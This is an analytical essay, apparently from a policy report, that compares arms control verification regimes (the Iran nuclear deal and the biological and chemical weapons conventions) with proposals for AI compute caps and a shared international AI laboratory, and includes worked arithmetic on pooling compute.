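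Besides cutting centrifuges, the deal had to limit Iran's enriched uranium, because partly enriched uranium takes less work to bring to weapons grade. It capped enrichment at 3.67 percent and Iran's stock at 300 kilograms of uranium compound, which contains about 7 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA assumes that a bomb takes 25 kilograms. To get under the limit, Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched material to Russia.

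The same formula applies to a training run, where *W* is the number of FLOP the run needs, *N* is the number of chips and *s* is the speed of each chip. Better algorithms lower *W*, much as starting with partly enriched uranium does, but there is no physical stockpile of them for inspectors to weigh.

Iran put the other 13,000 or so centrifuges into storage at its main enrichment plant in Natanz instead of destroying them. The IAEA monitored them with seals and cameras, and Iran could take machines out only to replace broken ones. Seals can't keep the owner out, but they let inspectors detect that the owner has gone in. Reinstalling the machines then takes months, which gives other governments time to act.

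### What Iran got back

In return, the United States, the European Union and the United Nations lifted sanctions on Iran's oil, banks and trade in January 2016. Iran had received this relief in full for 28 months when Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and began restoring American sanctions. The IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying, but Trump objected that the main limits would expire after 10 to 15 years and that the deal left out Iran's missiles.

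European governments wanted to continue the deal, but most of their large companies stopped trading with Iran because they could not risk losing American customers and banks. Much of what Iran had bargained for was business with private companies, and no government could order them to trade.

The deal also protected the two sides unequally. If Iran seriously broke the terms, any of the other major parties could bring back United Nations sanctions, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto them. This was close to the veto-free penalty Baruch had wanted, and Britain, France and Germany used it in September 2025. The deal set no penalty for an American withdrawal, so Iran's only remedy was to stop complying as well.

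Iran waited a year and then broke the deal's limits in steps. From mid-2019 it exceeded the limits on its uranium stock and on enrichment. It began to reinstall centrifuges that the deal had put into storage, and it built newer models that worked several times faster. In 2021 it started enriching to 60 percent, a level that takes about 99 percent of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. By June 2025 it again had about nine tonnes of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kilograms at 60 percent. Even the 6,100 old centrifuges allowed under the deal could have finished enriching enough of this for one bomb in less than a week, although building the weapon would have taken longer.

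Iran quickly recovered the centrifuges it had stored, but it had to produce the exported uranium again from the beginning. This difference gives a party worried about cheating a reason to prefer destruction or removal, and a party worried about being unable to recover its equipment a reason to prefer storage. Chips in a monitored store would be as easy to take back as centrifuges, but they would lose value faster. If compute elsewhere kept growing 2.6-fold a year, a store holding a tenth of the world's compute would hold about 0.6 percent of it after three years.

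### The strikes and the position now

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States joined in. Until then IAEA inspectors had visited Iranian facilities almost daily, even though the deal had collapsed. The agency withdrew them by the end of the month for their safety, and Iran then kept them away from nearly all its sites. A second war with the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. The heaviest fighting was over by April, but there were still strikes in November.

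In a report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA said it could not verify the location or condition of the 440.9 kilograms of enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. By the agency's standard, that is enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors had made only one visit since the first strikes, to the Bushehr power plant in September, JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reported. The agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council that month, for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

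Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in October that he saw no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the bombed sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). Iran says that inspections cannot resume until the American military threat ends. No negotiations are under way, and the day before the report Trump suggested that he did not need a deal. Without inspections, Iran's breakout time is unknown. Iran may have few working centrifuges, but it may also have uranium that needs very little further enrichment.

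Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' authority as cover for their attacks. In November, when the US State Department offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, Iranian officials said the reward could tempt inspectors to spy. Grossi answered that his inspectors would work to protect confidential information. There is no public proof that inspection data guided the bombing, and the United States and Israel had plenty of other intelligence. But any government deciding whether to admit inspectors will notice that Iran's declared and inspected sites were among the targets. Iraq gave the same reason for obstructing inspectors in the 1990s, with some justification.

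One could also draw the opposite lesson. While the deal was in force, Iran had no uranium enriched to 60 percent, and an attack would have been much harder to justify. Leaving the deal left the United States free to impose sanctions, but it also ended the limits on Iran's nuclear program and, after the strikes, the United States lost most of its ability to see what Iran had left.

### Stricter checks and longer life

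*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scores the inspection rules of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. The scores depend most on the number of inspection tools in each agreement and how deep inspectors could go. They also reflect whether inspections happened automatically, how much of a weapon's life they covered, who carried them out, and whether the agreement provided for satellites and other national means of observation. The scores do not include how long each agreement lasted, so the table adds the dates to show whether the most closely inspected agreements survived longest.

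| Agreement | Score | In force | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| START I, on American and Soviet long-range weapons | 58.7 | 1994–2009 | Expired on schedule |
| New START | 56.8 | 2011–2026 | Expired after Russia had suspended it |
| INF Treaty | 53.7 | 1988–2019 | United States withdrew |
| Iran deal | 48.8 | 2016–2018 in full | United States withdrew, then Iran stopped complying |
| Open Skies, on observation flights | 36.5 | Since 2002 | Continues without the United States and Russia |
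| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.8 | Since 1975 | Continues |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.4 | Since 1961 | Continues |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.8 | Since 1972 | Continues |

The four agreements with the strictest checks have all ended and the three with the weakest are still in force, but this does not mean that inspection shortens an agreement's life. START I and New START already had expiry dates when they were signed. The Seabed Treaty bans nuclear weapons on the ocean floor, where few states wanted to put them, so it needs few checks and its members have little reason to leave. An agreement can also remain in force while a member secretly breaks it, as the Soviet Union did with the Biological Weapons Convention.

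Wan and colleagues found that agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk weapons. Governments seem to insist on strict checks mainly where the temptation to cheat is strong, and those agreements are the most likely to break down anyway. The scores are also rough, since the team produced them at a two-day event in April 2026 and chose its own weights, which readers can change in an online tool. Eight agreements out of 31, picked because their scores are published in the text, are not enough to settle the question statistically.

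The INF ban lasted longer without inspections than with them, but in its later years neither side could prove its case about the disputed missile. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal even though inspectors could show that Iran was complying. Inspections can ease fears that the other side is cheating, but they do nothing to stop a party from leaving a deal it has decided is bad.

Wan and colleagues think the strictest agreements were possible because of "political symmetry", meaning that the two superpowers had equal reason and ability to demand inspections of each other. They find that agreements among many countries usually have weaker checks. The Iran deal doesn't fit this pattern well, because it had seven national parties and only one of them had to open its nuclear plants. It had the fourth-highest score in the table but lasted the shortest time, which suggests that a weaker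 party may accept strict inspection in exchange for economic relief, but only as long as the stronger party keeps providing the relief.

For AI, Wan and colleagues expect reporting requirements and checks triggered by particular events to be more feasible than deep access to systems and training data. They are probably right about what governments and companies would accept, but a developer that intended to break a cap would leave the forbidden run out of its reports.

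## The Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions

The treaties on battleships and missiles limited things that only governments bought. Biological and chemical weapons are harder to separate from civilian industry, because vaccine plants and pesticide factories, many of them privately owned, already have much of the equipment needed to make them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it for years. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sends inspectors into private factories under rules that the chemical industry helped to write.

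### The Soviet germ weapons program

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise not to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins in types or amounts that have no peaceful justification. The rule depends on purpose, so a laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to make a weapon. According to *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, 2000), many of the governments that negotiated the treaty saw little military use for such weapons, which probably made them less worried about cheating. A member that suspected another of cheating could ask the United Nations Security Council to investigate, but the Soviet Union could veto the investigation.

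The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its program. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an organization that officially made drugs and vaccines, to hide much of the work. The highest estimates put the whole program's workforce at 60,000 people at its peak.

In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and American officials suspected a weapons plant but could not prove it. Much of the rest came from people who had worked in the Soviet weapons program. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989, and Kanatjan Alibekov, the organization's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992. That same year, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that offensive weapons work had taken place in Sverdlovsk. Russian diplomats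 later returned to the tainted meat explanation, according to *The BWC Protocol* (Ward 2004).

Satellite photographs of Biopreparat's buildings could not show what its staff were growing. An AI agreement might face the same problem and have to rely on employees willing to report a forbidden training run.

### The plan for inspections

News of the Soviet and Iraqi programs persuaded members to negotiate a protocol on inspections, and talks began in Geneva in 1995. Under the draft, each country would declare laboratories and factories capable of weapons work. Inspectors would visit some of them routinely. They could also investigate a suspected violation if the protocol's executive council voted to allow it.

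The United States rejected the draft on 25 July 2001. In the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), its chief negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the methods of the chemical treaty could not work for biology. The ingredients of chemical weapons are toxic and corrosive, so a limited number of recognizable plants make them, whereas almost any sizable biological facility could do weapons work. Mahley estimated that the United States alone had thousands, if not tens of thousands, of relevant sites, and he expected any list of them to go out of date quickly.

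Some invented numbers illustrate his objection. Suppose a country has 10,000 relevant sites, declares 500 of them and receives 50 visits a year. The average site has a 0.5 percent chance of a visit each year, and if the government did its weapons work at an undeclared site, that site would receive no routine visits. Most visits would also go to the countries with the most biotechnology, which Mahley considered the least likely to cheat.

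Inspectors might find nothing even if they visited the right building. Ward, who was deputy head of the American delegation until February 2001, points out that equipment in a single room could produce a few kilograms of a biological agent, enough to sicken or kill thousands of people. A government would not need a stockpile, because a legitimate plant could grow a large amount from starter cultures within days. Mahley said his government had examined the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that they still would not produce reliable information.

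### Company secrets and the collapse of the talks

Mahley also warned that the draft would put "national security and confidential business information at risk". A drug plant's capacity can reveal how large a market the company expects, and the layout of its equipment can reveal how it keeps costs down. If the company covered up everything sensitive, a competitor or an unfriendly government could accuse it of hiding weapons.

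The drug industry had been making this argument for years. *Industry's Role, Concerns, and Interests in the Negotiation of a BWC Compliance* (Woollett, 1998) lists the industry's main fears as the loss of secrets, unwarranted damage to companies' reputations and expensive new rules. According to a 1999 bill in Congress, losing one bacterial strain during an inspection could cost a company billions of dollars.

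But the industry accepted some inspections. Klotz and colleagues came from the drug companies' trade association and from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which wanted a strong protocol. Both groups accepted declarations and investigations of suspected violations, and both wanted a plant's own managers to decide what inspectors could see. They disagreed about routine visits, which FAS considered essential and the companies considered too risky.

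It is hard to tell how much the companies influenced the decision. Before the rejection, Democracy Now!'s *Confidential Bush Administration Review Urges Scrapping Protocol Enforcing Ban of Biological Weapons* named biotechnology and drug companies, along with the Pentagon, among the protocol's most powerful opponents. Mahley denied that drug company lobbying had caused the rejection. The US government also had its own secrets to protect, because it had the most extensive biodefense program of any country in the talks.

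Ward argues that the talks would have failed anyway. Russia wanted a country to count as compliant if it held less than a set amount of each germ. It also wanted to exclude evidence from defectors, who had done much to expose the Soviet program. Iran, China and others demanded an end to Western countries' coordinated export controls, and Pakistan wanted a right to refuse investigations on national security grounds. Any one country could block agreement. Ward had worked for one side, but he cites the other delegations' own papers for most of these demands. The companies probably made it easier for the United States to reject the protocol but were not the main reason it failed.

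Groups of experts from the biopharmaceutical industry, working with the think tank CSIS (2004), proposed that inspectors could monitor the industry's sites without exposing trade secrets, and planned trial inspections to test the idea. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectorate.

### How inspectors work in a chemical plant

The Chemical Weapons Convention faces a similar dual-use problem. Thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint ink, takes only one step to turn into mustard agent. Like the biological treaty, the convention makes legality depend on purpose, so it also covers poisons that nobody has invented yet. It uses lists of chemicals, called schedules, to decide which companies must report and which plants inspectors visit. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for the US Congress, gives the main thresholds:

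| Chemicals | Yearly output that a plant must report | Yearly output that allows routine inspection | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons such as sarin and their final ingredients | 100 grams | 10 kilograms | 24 hours |
| Schedule 2: other key ingredients, such as thiodiglycol | 1 kilogram to 1 tonne | 10 kilograms to 10 tonnes | 48 hours |
| Schedule 3: common industrial chemicals with a history of weapons use, such as phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours |
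| Other organic chemicals | 30 or 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours |

Each government collects the reports and is responsible for every company on its territory. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague can visit a Schedule 2 site twice a year for up to 96 hours, but can stay only 24 hours at plants in the last two groups.

Under rules known as managed access, inspectors and the host country negotiate what the inspectors will do and where they may go. A company can cover equipment or keep inspectors out of a room. If it does, the host country must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' questions another way. For example, a company that would not reveal a reactor's temperature might offer a sample of what the reactor makes.

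At an April 1997 Senate hearing recorded in FAS's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a witness from a chemical company worried that inspectors could copy its process just by seeing how it had set up the production line. William Reinsch of the Commerce Department answered that officials would ask the company what it wanted to hide, then write an agreement that kept inspectors away from those things.

Kathleen Bailey, a weapons expert at a government laboratory, doubted that this would be enough. In a mock inspection of a rocket propellant plant, her colleagues took samples outside the building and worked out the ingredients and much of the process, all of which were classified. Supporters of the treaty expected the inspectors' instruments to test only for listed chemicals. Bailey replied that an inspector could carry a sampler disguised as a ballpoint pen and analyze the contents elsewhere. AI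 inspectors would face the same objection if they used a device designed to report only whether a training run had exceeded a cap, because owners would have to trust that nobody could extract any other information from it.

The Office of Technology Assessment accepted that inspections carried some risk, but thought they might add only marginally to the spying that companies already faced. In a 1992 survey, eight of the 11 chemical companies that responded had experienced attempts to steal their secrets.

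### Why the chemical companies agreed

Some American chemical companies made poison gas in the First World War, and the industry lobbied successfully against Senate approval of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons. Public anger over napalm and Agent Orange during the Vietnam War convinced many companies that military work was bad for their reputations. In 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned most of the country's chemical production capacity, began supporting a global ban on chemical weapons.

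By then American chemical companies no longer made chemical weapons, so a ban would not reduce their sales. They also expected a treaty eventually and preferred to help write it. In 1989 industry representatives from around the world met diplomats at a conference in Canberra, and the industry then set up a forum to advise the negotiators in Geneva. The American association also tested the reporting forms and inspection procedures.

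The companies were sometimes more willing than their governments to accept inspections. In 1991 the American association and its foreign counterparts proposed random inspections of every plant capable of making chemical weapons or their ingredients. This would have spread inspections across many countries, instead of mainly burdening the Western companies that made the listed chemicals. The US government liked the idea at first, but then worried about inspectors visiting sensitive military sites and negotiated a narrower rule.

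Few companies expected frequent inspections. Fred Webber, the association's president, told the Senate that only about 200 American facilities, roughly 1 percent of the country's chemical plants, would have to both file reports and undergo inspections. A White House fact sheet, FAS's *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, estimated that the treaty would affect about 2,000 companies, 1,800 of which would only have to check a box on a form.

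Staying out would also have cost money, because the treaty restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries that have not joined. The association estimated that American companies could lose $600 million a year in sales if the United States did not join. That was only about 1 percent of the industry's exports, but it could still be a good reason to support the treaty, because the companies kept their factories and could go on selling everything they already sold.

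### Stockpiles and violations

The governments that owned chemical weapons gave up far more. NACWC, India's authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, reports that eight countries declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, and that the last of it was destroyed in July 2023. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*, Russia had declared roughly 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000. The treaty originally gave the United States ten years to destroy its stockpile, but the work took 26.

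Inspectors can confirm that a government has destroyed the weapons it declares, but they may miss the ones it hides. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and its declared stockpile was gone by the following year. The OPCW later blamed the Syrian government for two attacks with the nerve agent sarin in 2017 (al-bab, *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons*, 2021). Syria had either kept some sarin or made more. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) reports that a gas cylinder dropped from a government helicopter killed about 43 people in the town of Douma in April 2018. In 2021 the other members suspended Syria's voting rights.

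The inspectors learned much more after President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. The new government let them visit suspected sites, interview former weapons experts and read documents that Syria had withheld for more than a decade. They found munitions, equipment and facilities that Assad's government had never declared, according to the Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR). Hiru News reported in *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* that in July 2026 the OPCW restored Syria's voting rights and approved plans to destroy some of the newly declared materials.

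Other countries besides Syria are suspected of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 2023 the United States accused Russia, Iran and Myanmar of having undeclared stockpiles, according to The Malaysian Insight's *US destroys its last chemical weapons* (2023). At the time, Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan had not joined the treaty. Ukraine has asked the OPCW to investigate alleged Russian use on the battlefield. Dutch military intelligence has linked at least three Ukrainian deaths to chemical weapons, and more than 2,500 injured people have reported symptoms, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Ukraine Urges Investigation into Alleged Russian Chemical Weapons Use*.

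### The surprise inspection that nobody has requested

A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection of any site in that member's territory, declared or not. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The failed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention would have required a vote to start an investigation, which a suspected country's allies could have blocked much more easily.

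As of July 2025, no member had requested a challenge inspection, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Members have preferred to arrange special missions case by case, in countries including Syria, Iraq, Ukraine and Britain.

Several reasons seem plausible. The accuser might have to reveal how it learned about the site. If inspectors found nothing, perhaps because the suspect had moved the evidence, the suspect could claim to have been cleared. The suspect might also demand to inspect one of the accuser's military bases in return. And if an American company refused to open its plant, the Office of Technology Assessment expected officials to need a criminal search warrant, and the United States would not violate the treaty if a court denied one.

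Many members have not made the practical arrangements for inspections either. By May 2025, 51 of the 193 had not named an airport or other entry point for inspectors, and 107 had not said which radio frequencies the teams could use. Governments have had little reason to fear a surprise inspection, though the possibility of one may still deter some cheating.

### Are chips more like chemicals or germs?

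Some proposals for AI inspections take the OPCW as their model. The largest data centers resemble chemical plants in some ways. There are far fewer of them than biological laboratories, and they have recognizable power and cooling equipment. Size also matters more than in biology, because a large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, while a dangerous batch of germs might need one room for a few days. Regular inspections of large sites would therefore have some chance of catching a forbidden run in progress.

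Inside the building, however, the problem is closer to that of biological weapons, because the same chips can run both permitted and forbidden work. A plant that makes nerve agent may leave traces on its pipes or in the soil outside, which inspectors can sample. A computation leaves logs and a finished model, but the owner can delete the logs and copy the model elsewhere. Inspectors would need records that the owner could not alter, and those records might reveal as much about a company's methods as Bailey's samples did about rocket propellant.

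Under a FLOP cap, inspectors would not have to judge a run's purpose, but the cap would have the same weakness as Russia's proposal on germs, because any run below the limit would be legal regardless of its purpose. The chemical treaty avoids this by using amounts only to decide who must report and receive inspectors. A chemical weapon is illegal even in a quantity too small to report. An AI treaty could combine a FLOP cap with a ban on certain dangerous uses, although inspectors would struggle to enforce the ban on small systems. As algorithms improve and a dangerous model needs fewer chips, AI would become more like biology, and routine inspections would catch less.

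The chemical industry's cooperation is good evidence that private companies will accept foreign inspectors under the right conditions, and even the more reluctant drug companies accepted investigations of suspected violations. Neither industry was asked to hand over its plants, so their record is no evidence that companies would contribute chips to a joint laboratory. Chemical companies also supported a ban on something they had already stopped making. A cloud company under inspection would be in a similar position, but a frontier developer under a cap would lose future products.

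## Proposals for a shared international AI laboratory

Chemical companies accepted foreign inspectors partly because they could keep their factories. Members of a shared AI laboratory would have to give up more, because they would contribute compute, or the money to buy it, to an institution they governed together. Researchers have published several designs since 2023, and those that would do most to restrain a race also require the most from chip owners. In practice, the shared computers that European governments pay for are new ones.

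### One laboratory and a ban elsewhere

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, proposed "the Island" in the Financial Times in April 2023. Under his plan, governments would confine the most powerful AI to one highly secure facility cut off from outside networks. Companies could sell its systems only after researchers had proved them safe.

Later that year, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a similar idea in more detail in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that outperforms humans at most work. MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to train advanced AI. Member states would order cloud companies to block any other training run above a fixed size, check one another's enforcement, and refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out. The laboratory would begin with models about as capable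 as GPT-4, try to make them provably safe, and build stronger ones only if it succeeded.

Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10^24 FLOP, a tenth or less of what OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-4. At the computing speed given in the 2025 draft treaty, the 300 H100s that Princeton bought for academic research could exceed that limit in less than six weeks. Princeton owns its chips, so a rule for cloud companies would not cover it. Enforcing the ban would require a register of chips, which the paper also proposes, and inspectors at many sites unconnected to frontier developers.

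Under MAGIC, countries would pool the right to train large models more than they would pool chips. Like any cap, this would mainly restrict frontier developers, while other companies could keep building narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging. In return, member states would share the laboratory's scientific results, perhaps including new medicines, and later the profits from its general-purpose systems. Only a small, vetted group would take part in the research, so most members would be accepting a bargain like the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

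The paper cites the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, as a precedent for such a ban. But chemical companies could sell substitutes, while frontier developers under MAGIC would have no obvious substitute for their next model. Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately set aside political feasibility. They imagine the United States and a few other countries starting with national bans and then turning these into a treaty.

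### Adding compute in small steps

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, proposes a civilian project that companies and countries would join gradually. He calls it a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. Its members would first build data centers secure enough to resist the best-equipped spy agencies. They would then work together on safety, for example by letting each company's experts attack the others' models. They would combine compute and algorithms only after these two steps, to build AI well beyond human level and distribute weaker versions of it around the world.

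Members would contribute compute in steps. One company might contribute 1 percent of its compute, a second would match it, the first would go to 3 percent, and so on. Members could also sign promises that take effect only when enough others have signed. This is a good answer to the sequencing problem that helped to block the Baruch Plan, because compute divides easily into hours, and a company can stop lending it next month if the others don't follow. But a company that has explained its algorithms to a rival cannot take the explanation back.

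The steps would have to go a long way before the laboratory led the field. If *n* companies own equal amounts of compute and each contributes a fraction *f*, the laboratory has *nf* and each company keeps 1 − *f*. The laboratory is larger than any one member when

*f* > 1 / (*n* + 1)

With five equal companies, each would have to contribute more than a sixth.

Brundage thinks companies might join to avoid harsher regulation or nationalization, to win government business, or because they believe in the idea. Governments would probably have to exempt them from antitrust law. These reasons seem stronger for a company such as Nvidia, which could sell chips to the project, than for a developer that is ahead of its rivals. Brundage leaves open how members would sell what they build and whether the project would do military work. He says he isn't sure his plan is the right one.

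### European and middle-power versions

*CERN for AI*, a paper by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues for the International Center for Future Generations, a European think tank, estimates that a laboratory would cost €30–35 billion over three years. Their detailed estimate of €31.5 billion includes €13 billion for 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", €5 billion for the connections between them, and €6.5 billion for buildings and cooling. A staff of 3,000 would cost €4.5 billion, energy €1.5 billion and other operations €1 billion.

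Each superchip contains two AI chips, so the laboratory would have about 1 million H100-equivalents. In 2024 Juijn and colleagues expected this to be competitive by 2026, but OpenAI was already using about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Members might raise the money through joint EU borrowing and private investment. If the laboratory failed, it could recover some of the cost by renting out its chips, which most large research projects cannot do, although the chips would lose value quickly.

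A second report, the International Center for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, proposes a structure for the laboratory. The first members would be European countries and a few trusted partners, such as Canada. Representatives of the members would set strategy, a director would run the laboratory day to day, and companies could advise but not vote. Full members would vote and see sensitive research, while partial members would pay less and take part only in research that isn't sensitive.

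*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a plan for a wider group of "bridge powers", countries with money and AI researchers but too little of either to compete alone. It puts the United States' share of the world's AI compute at about 75 percent, China's at 15 percent and the European Union's at 5 percent. The partners would pool planned data centers, researchers and data at a few core sites. Each could contribute what it had most of, and its access to the resulting models would depend on how much it contributed.

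According to the plan, 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. This count includes people who have already left for American companies, so the partners would have to persuade many of them to return. The cost forecasts are also uncertain. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading cluster will cost about $21 billion in 2028, but they cite another forecast of hundreds of billions.

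| Proposal | What members would pool | Large training runs elsewhere | Expected members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues | All development of advanced AI | Members ban them | Eventually every country |
| Brundage | Safety work first, then a growing share of compute | Legal at first | The United States and its allies, then others including China |
| Juijn and colleagues | Money for new chips | Legal | EU countries, later some others |
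| Abecassis and colleagues | Money, planned data centers, researchers and data | Legal | Countries other than the United States and China |

### How CERN works

CERN is a popular model because European governments have run it together since 1954. It owns its particle accelerators near Geneva. Each member government pays a yearly contribution based on its national income, and CERN's founding rules cap any one member's share at a quarter. Germany, the largest contributor, pays about a fifth. But each member has one vote on the governing council, and a simple majority settles most questions. Physicists, many from non-member countries, compete for time on the machines by submitting scientific proposals. The founding convention forbids military work and requires CERN to make its results public.

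Members paid for accelerators that none of them already owned, and they kept their national physics laboratories. Particle physics earns little money and has few direct military uses, so no member gave up a commercial or military lead by joining. The same rules would suit the United States badly in an AI laboratory. It would probably supply far more than a quarter of the compute but have one vote like every other member, and its rivals could use the results that the laboratory published.

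### EuroHPC and the gigafactories

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, or EuroHPC, is a closer precedent because it shares computers. The European Union pays up to half the cost of a supercomputer, and the countries that want to use it pay the rest. EuroHPC owns the largest machines, and a computing center in one of the countries runs each one. The EU and the countries receive computing time in proportion to what they paid. Countries that pay more for a machine also have more votes on buying it. At LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland with almost 12,000 AMD chips, half the time belongs to the EU and half to a group of countries led by Finland.

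EuroHPC's rules are fairer to large contributors than CERN's, but its machines are small by the standards of AI companies. According to Juijn and colleagues, its eight supercomputers had a total of about 32,000 AI chips in 2024, most of them older models, while Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million. Jupiter, a newer machine in Germany, has 24,000.

The EU now wants much larger sites, which it calls AI gigafactories. On 30 July 2026 the European Commission invited bids to build up to seven of them. It offered up to €10 billion of EU and national money and expected at least €20 billion from private investors (Avcioglu, 2026, *EU launches tender for up to 7 AI gigafactories*). Groups of companies, investors and public bodies would build the sites, and EuroHPC and the participating countries would then buy computing time on them. Eighteen countries have signed up to do so, according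 to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*.

Most of the public money is not yet certain. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, reports that only about €1 billion is committed. This matches the EU's maximum contribution in the first of two phases, which is €100 million for each of four smaller projects and €200 million for each of three larger ones. Even the full €30 billion is about what four American hyperscalers spent in two weeks in the third quarter of 2026.

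ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* gives the required sizes relative to Europe's most powerful existing AI site. Each smaller project must begin with at least as many advanced chips as that site has and then triple the number. Each larger one must reach at least four times as many as the site has. If the existing site is Jupiter, the seven gigafactories would need about 576,000 chips in total. If each chip is equivalent to 2.5 H100s, as Nvidia's Blackwell chips are, that equals 1.4 million H100s, less than OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025. Newer chips would raise the figure, but competitors will also buy them.

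None of the seven sites exists yet. Bids were due by 12 November 2026, and the Commission expects to choose the winners early in 2027. A site may take up to 18 months to open after its owners sign a contract, so most will open in 2028 at the earliest. Abecassis and colleagues had counted on five gigafactories with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. The sites will also depend on the United States for hardware, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm.

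CERN, EuroHPC and the gigafactories show that friendly governments can share the cost of expensive machines. But the members paid for new machines, or for time on them, and did not give up any they already had. These projects are therefore weak evidence that the owner of a large cluster would give it to a joint laboratory.

### The case for refusing

An adviser to the American government could object to pooling compute because a joint laboratory would need most of the world's frontier compute to matter, and most of that would have to come from the United States. The United States would lose its lead and share the benefits with countries that contributed little and might outvote it. Its secrets could leak, and the host country could seize the machines. Supporters have an answer to each objection, but some of their answers would leave the laboratory much weaker.

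The laboratory's compute needs depend on its task. Matching OpenAI at the end of 2025 would have taken about 9 percent of the AI compute sold by then, and the laboratory would have had to grow as fast as OpenAI to keep up. Abecassis and colleagues argue that better methods can replace some compute. They cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek, though they admit that its models performed worse than the leading ones.

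A laboratory that did only safety research could be much smaller. Its staff could study how models work and test them for dangerous behavior, and the largest owner of computing power would keep its lead. Brundage suggests that companies could let outside researchers study their best models on site or through a restricted connection, without handing over copies. A safety laboratory would probably be the easiest kind to set up, but it could not slow down a developer that ignored its findings.

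### A worked example

Suppose three countries own 75, 15 and 10 percent of the world's compute, and each percentage point is worth 1 to its owner. They put all of it into a laboratory that makes the total *m* times as valuable, and divide the benefits equally. Each country then receives 100*m*/3. The largest owner does at least as well as before when

100*m* / 3 ≥ 75, that is, when *m* ≥ 2.25.

Pooling must therefore make the compute worth 2.25 times as much before the largest owner breaks even. The owner of 15 percent breaks even at 0.45 and the owner of 10 percent at 0.3, so both would gain even if the laboratory wasted half of the pooled compute. Adding members makes the problem worse, because in a group of *n* an owner with a share *s* breaks even at *m* = *ns*, which is 7.5 for the largest owner in a group of ten.

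If access depends on contributions instead, the largest owner receives 75*m* and gains whenever *m* is above 1. Under a compromise that divided a fifth of the benefits equally and the rest in proportion to contributions, the largest owner would gain whenever *m* is above 1.125. At 1.125, the smallest owner would already have 16.5 instead of 10. An improvement of that size is plausible because companies now duplicate one another's work and keep useful discoveries secret, but nobody has measured it.

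The arithmetic may also explain why European countries find pooling easier to discuss. Three partners contributing 40, 35 and 25 percent of the compute could split the benefits equally, with none of them worse off, if pooling made the compute worth 1.2 times as much. Countries with similar holdings have little lead to give up, but those now discussing a joint laboratory own only a small share of the world's compute.

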